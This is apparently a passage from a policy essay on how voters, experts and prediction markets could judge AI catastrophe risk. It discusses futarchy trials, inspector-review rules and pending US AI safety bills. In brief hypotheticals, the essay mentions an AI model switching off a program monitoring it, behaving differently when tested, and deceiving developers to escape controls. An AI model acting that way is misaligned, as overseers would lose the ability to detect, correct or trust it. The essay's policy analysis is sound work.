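But somebody still has to judge how much the warning should change the estimated chance of catastrophe. Suppose experts start with a 2 percent chance of catastrophe and think the warning has an 80 percent chance of appearing if a catastrophe is on the way and a 20 percent chance if it isn't. If the warning appears, they should raise their estimate to about 7.5 percent, and if it doesn't, they should lower it to about 0.5 percent. The market can't test whether the 80 and 20 percent figures are right. Nor can anyone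 work out the chance of catastrophe from the market price, which would be 21 cents if that chance were 1 percent and 23 cents if it were 5 percent. Companies might also hide incidents if they knew that a higher count would bring stricter rules.

Organisers can also pay forecasters for predicting one another's answers. In a simple version, two teams of forecasters work on the same question without contact, and each forecaster earns more the closer their estimate is to the other team's median. Someone who expects the other team to study the question carefully and answer honestly has a good reason to do the same. Because payment depends only on the teams' estimates, forecasters don't have to wait until 2100 to be paid, and the method works even for questions about extinction.

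The weakness of mutual scoring is that forecasters earn money by agreeing with each other, whether or not they are right. If everyone expects everyone else to write 1 percent, a forecaster who has found evidence for 10 percent does best to write 1 percent too. Mutual scoring can therefore get careful work out of people who have the same evidence, but it can't correct mistakes that the evidence causes. It would probably work better if forecasters also had to publish their reasons, because one person's good argument could then change what everyone expects the others to write.

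### Trials of futarchy

The trials so far have been small, and most have involved cryptocurrency organisations, whose members are used to voting and trading online. MetaDAO, for example, uses conditional markets to judge proposals by their expected effect on the price of its token. Predicting that effect is much easier than predicting national welfare, because anyone can look up the price at any time.

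Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* describes a 2025 trial that was more informative because it compared a market with a committee. Optimism, a group of linked blockchains, let each choose five projects from the same list of 22. Each chosen project would receive 100,000 of Optimism's tokens. The grants were meant to increase users' deposits in the projects' services over the next 84 days. After excluding 4,122 suspected bots, the organisers had 430 forecasters, who made 5,898 trades with play money.

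The market and the committee each chose five projects, and two of their choices were the same. Deposits in the market's choices grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the committee's. But one project, Balancer & Beets, accounted for most of the difference, and the committee had ranked it sixth, one point behind the project in fifth place. The market chose the two best performers but also the worst one, and three differing choices on each side are far too few to show which method is better.

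The market's prices were very poor forecasts. They implied that deposits in its five projects would grow by about $239 million, but deposits grew by only about $31 million. The market's favourite, Rocket Pool, was forecast to gain $59 million and gained nothing, apparently because of confusion over which deposits counted. Optimism suggests that play money partly caused the errors, since forecasters lost nothing by exaggerating, and some may have traded to win grants for projects they liked. A market can rank options fairly well while getting all the amounts wrong. That may be good enough for choosing grants, but not for deciding whether a risk is above a limit.

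A committee member objected that the comparison was unfair, because the committee had received little more than names on a spreadsheet and some members left parts of their ballots blank. The member thought choosing projects at random would have been a better control. Optimism replied that the committee had been free to run its usual process.

The trial also left out half of Hanson's design. Forecasters estimated how much each project would grow with a grant, but not how much it would grow without one, so a project that was about to grow anyway looked like a good choice. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* studies the effect of the grants separately, by comparing projects on either side of the cutoff, but few of the 22 projects are close enough to the cutoff for a convincing comparison.

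Another experiment, *AI Safety Research Futarchy*, uses conditional markets in choosing AI safety research projects for a programme called MARS. Its organisers found no single measure of good research, so they chose several yes-or-no outcomes and averaged the markets' estimates. If a small research programme has trouble defining success, a country will have much more trouble writing a welfare index that covers extinction.

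*Resolving the Filecoin RetroPGF Round 2 Prediction Markets* describes markets in which people bet on which projects would finish in the best-funded and worst-funded tenths of a funding round. They traded noticeably more on the top projects than on the bottom ones. If traders are generally more interested in successes, that would be a problem for a government that wanted markets to warn it about failures. None of these trials involved a rare disaster, so they provide much better evidence about whether people can run such markets than about whether the markets could help prevent a catastrophe.

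### A public limit and an expert estimate

Governments can divide the work between voters and experts without betting. Parliament could set the highest acceptable risk, and an agency could estimate whether a given AI model exceeds it. Voters are best placed to judge how much risk is acceptable, and they can replace a parliament that sets the limit too high or too low.

The estimate is the least reliable part of this arrangement. If parliament allowed at most one serious failure in 10,000 uses, an agency would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that a model met the limit. The trials would also have to resemble real use, and the model would have to behave the same way whether or not it was being tested. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that nobody can yet say when a model has had enough testing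 to count as safe. A numerical limit could then give a false impression of precision, since the agency would be choosing its estimate from a range that extends far above and below the limit.

Citizens could also check the experts. A panel of specialists would estimate the danger and recommend rules, and an assembly chosen by lot could send the recommendation back with questions. Its members could find out who pays the specialists, hear from a scientist who disagrees with them, and notice if they had ignored the main objection, though they couldn't tell whether an estimate of 1 percent should have been 3 percent. The assembly would protect better against missed catastrophes if it could also demand a recommendation on a danger the specialists had not taken up. Brennan's epistocratic council has a veto but could not do this.

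A third arrangement lets a minority of experts order a review. When a missed catastrophe is much worse than a false alarm, the best rule for a group can be to let a minority impose precautions, but a permanent veto for a few people is hard to accept. A review is a much smaller burden than a ban. Suppose 12 inspectors independently examine a new model, each with a 30 percent chance of noticing a real danger and a 5 percent chance of giving a false warning. If any three of them could order a three-month delay and an outside test, they would delay 75 percent of dangerous models and 2 percent of safe ones. If a majority had to agree, they would delay only about 4 percent of dangerous models. The advantage of the minority rule shrinks if the inspectors all rely on the same tests, and it could disappear if the company picks the inspectors.

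### The bills before Congress

Three bills in the United States Congress, none of them yet law, show how legislators propose to divide this work. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

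| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Main control | Models must meet government safety standards | Companies need approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |

Who does the testing matters because the testers produce the risk estimate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a rule requiring tests before release is only as strong as the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government office that would oversee them. With only about five companies at the frontier, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. A private assessor that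 wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, though a government office that recruits from the same five companies may not be very independent either.

The descriptions of these bills include no figure for acceptable risk. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders that the government, not AI companies, should set binding safety standards. This leaves open what the government should aim for. Under the SAFE AI Act, officials would set the standards and test models against them, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Secretary serves an elected president, so voters would have some remote influence over what counts as unacceptable.

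The same bill would let CAISI limit how fast the capabilities of AI models grow. Polls show that most Americans want slower development, so CAISI could use this power to carry out the public's wishes. But deciding how much to slow development involves medicines, jobs and competition with China as well as danger, and CAISI's staff have no special claim to make that decision. Congress could keep it by requiring its own vote on any limit that lasted more than, say, six months. Most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months, a long time at the current speed of AI development.

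Senator Adam Schiff, who introduced the MONITOR Act, wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that he was "far from an expert", and he supported placing independent monitors inside AI companies. This is ordinary democratic delegation, since Congress could take the work back.

### Can facts and values be separated?

Futarchy and the other schemes here assume that someone can estimate a danger without deciding how much it matters. That is nearly true when evidence is plentiful. For example, two engineers who disagree about speed limits can look at the same crash test and agree on the damage.

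When evidence is thin, values influence choices that look technical. Suppose that during a test, an AI model switches off a program that was monitoring it. One analyst counts this as an early sign that people could lose control of such models, and another counts it as a software fault. Each might reasonably consider whether it would be worse to miss a warning of catastrophe or to cause a needless delay. Philosophers of science call this problem inductive risk. Analysts have to decide whether to count the incident before they can calculate a probability, so they can't avoid the decision by reporting a probability and letting politicians act on it, as is commonly suggested.

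Legislators sometimes make such choices for the analysts. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act defined a "critical safety incident" to include events that harmed nobody. Unlike some state laws, it left out cases in which a model deceives its developers to escape their controls. An agency relying on reports made under that definition might hear about many faulty products but miss the behaviour that worries some researchers most.

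Voters and experts can still partly separate values from facts if experts report a range and voters decide in advance what to do when the range is wide. Suppose the acceptable risk is 0.1 percent and the experts can say only that the risk is between 0.01 and 5 percent. One rule would allow the model unless somebody shows that the risk is above the limit, and another would forbid it unless somebody shows that the risk is below it. Voters can choose between these rules without estimating the risk, and for an unprecedented danger the choice may matter more than the limit.

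The bills differ on this point. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, so a company whose model fell in the uncertain range would probably have to wait. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act's emergency power as being for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Officials would need evidence of danger to use that power, although the bill's ordinary safety standards could place more of the burden on developers.
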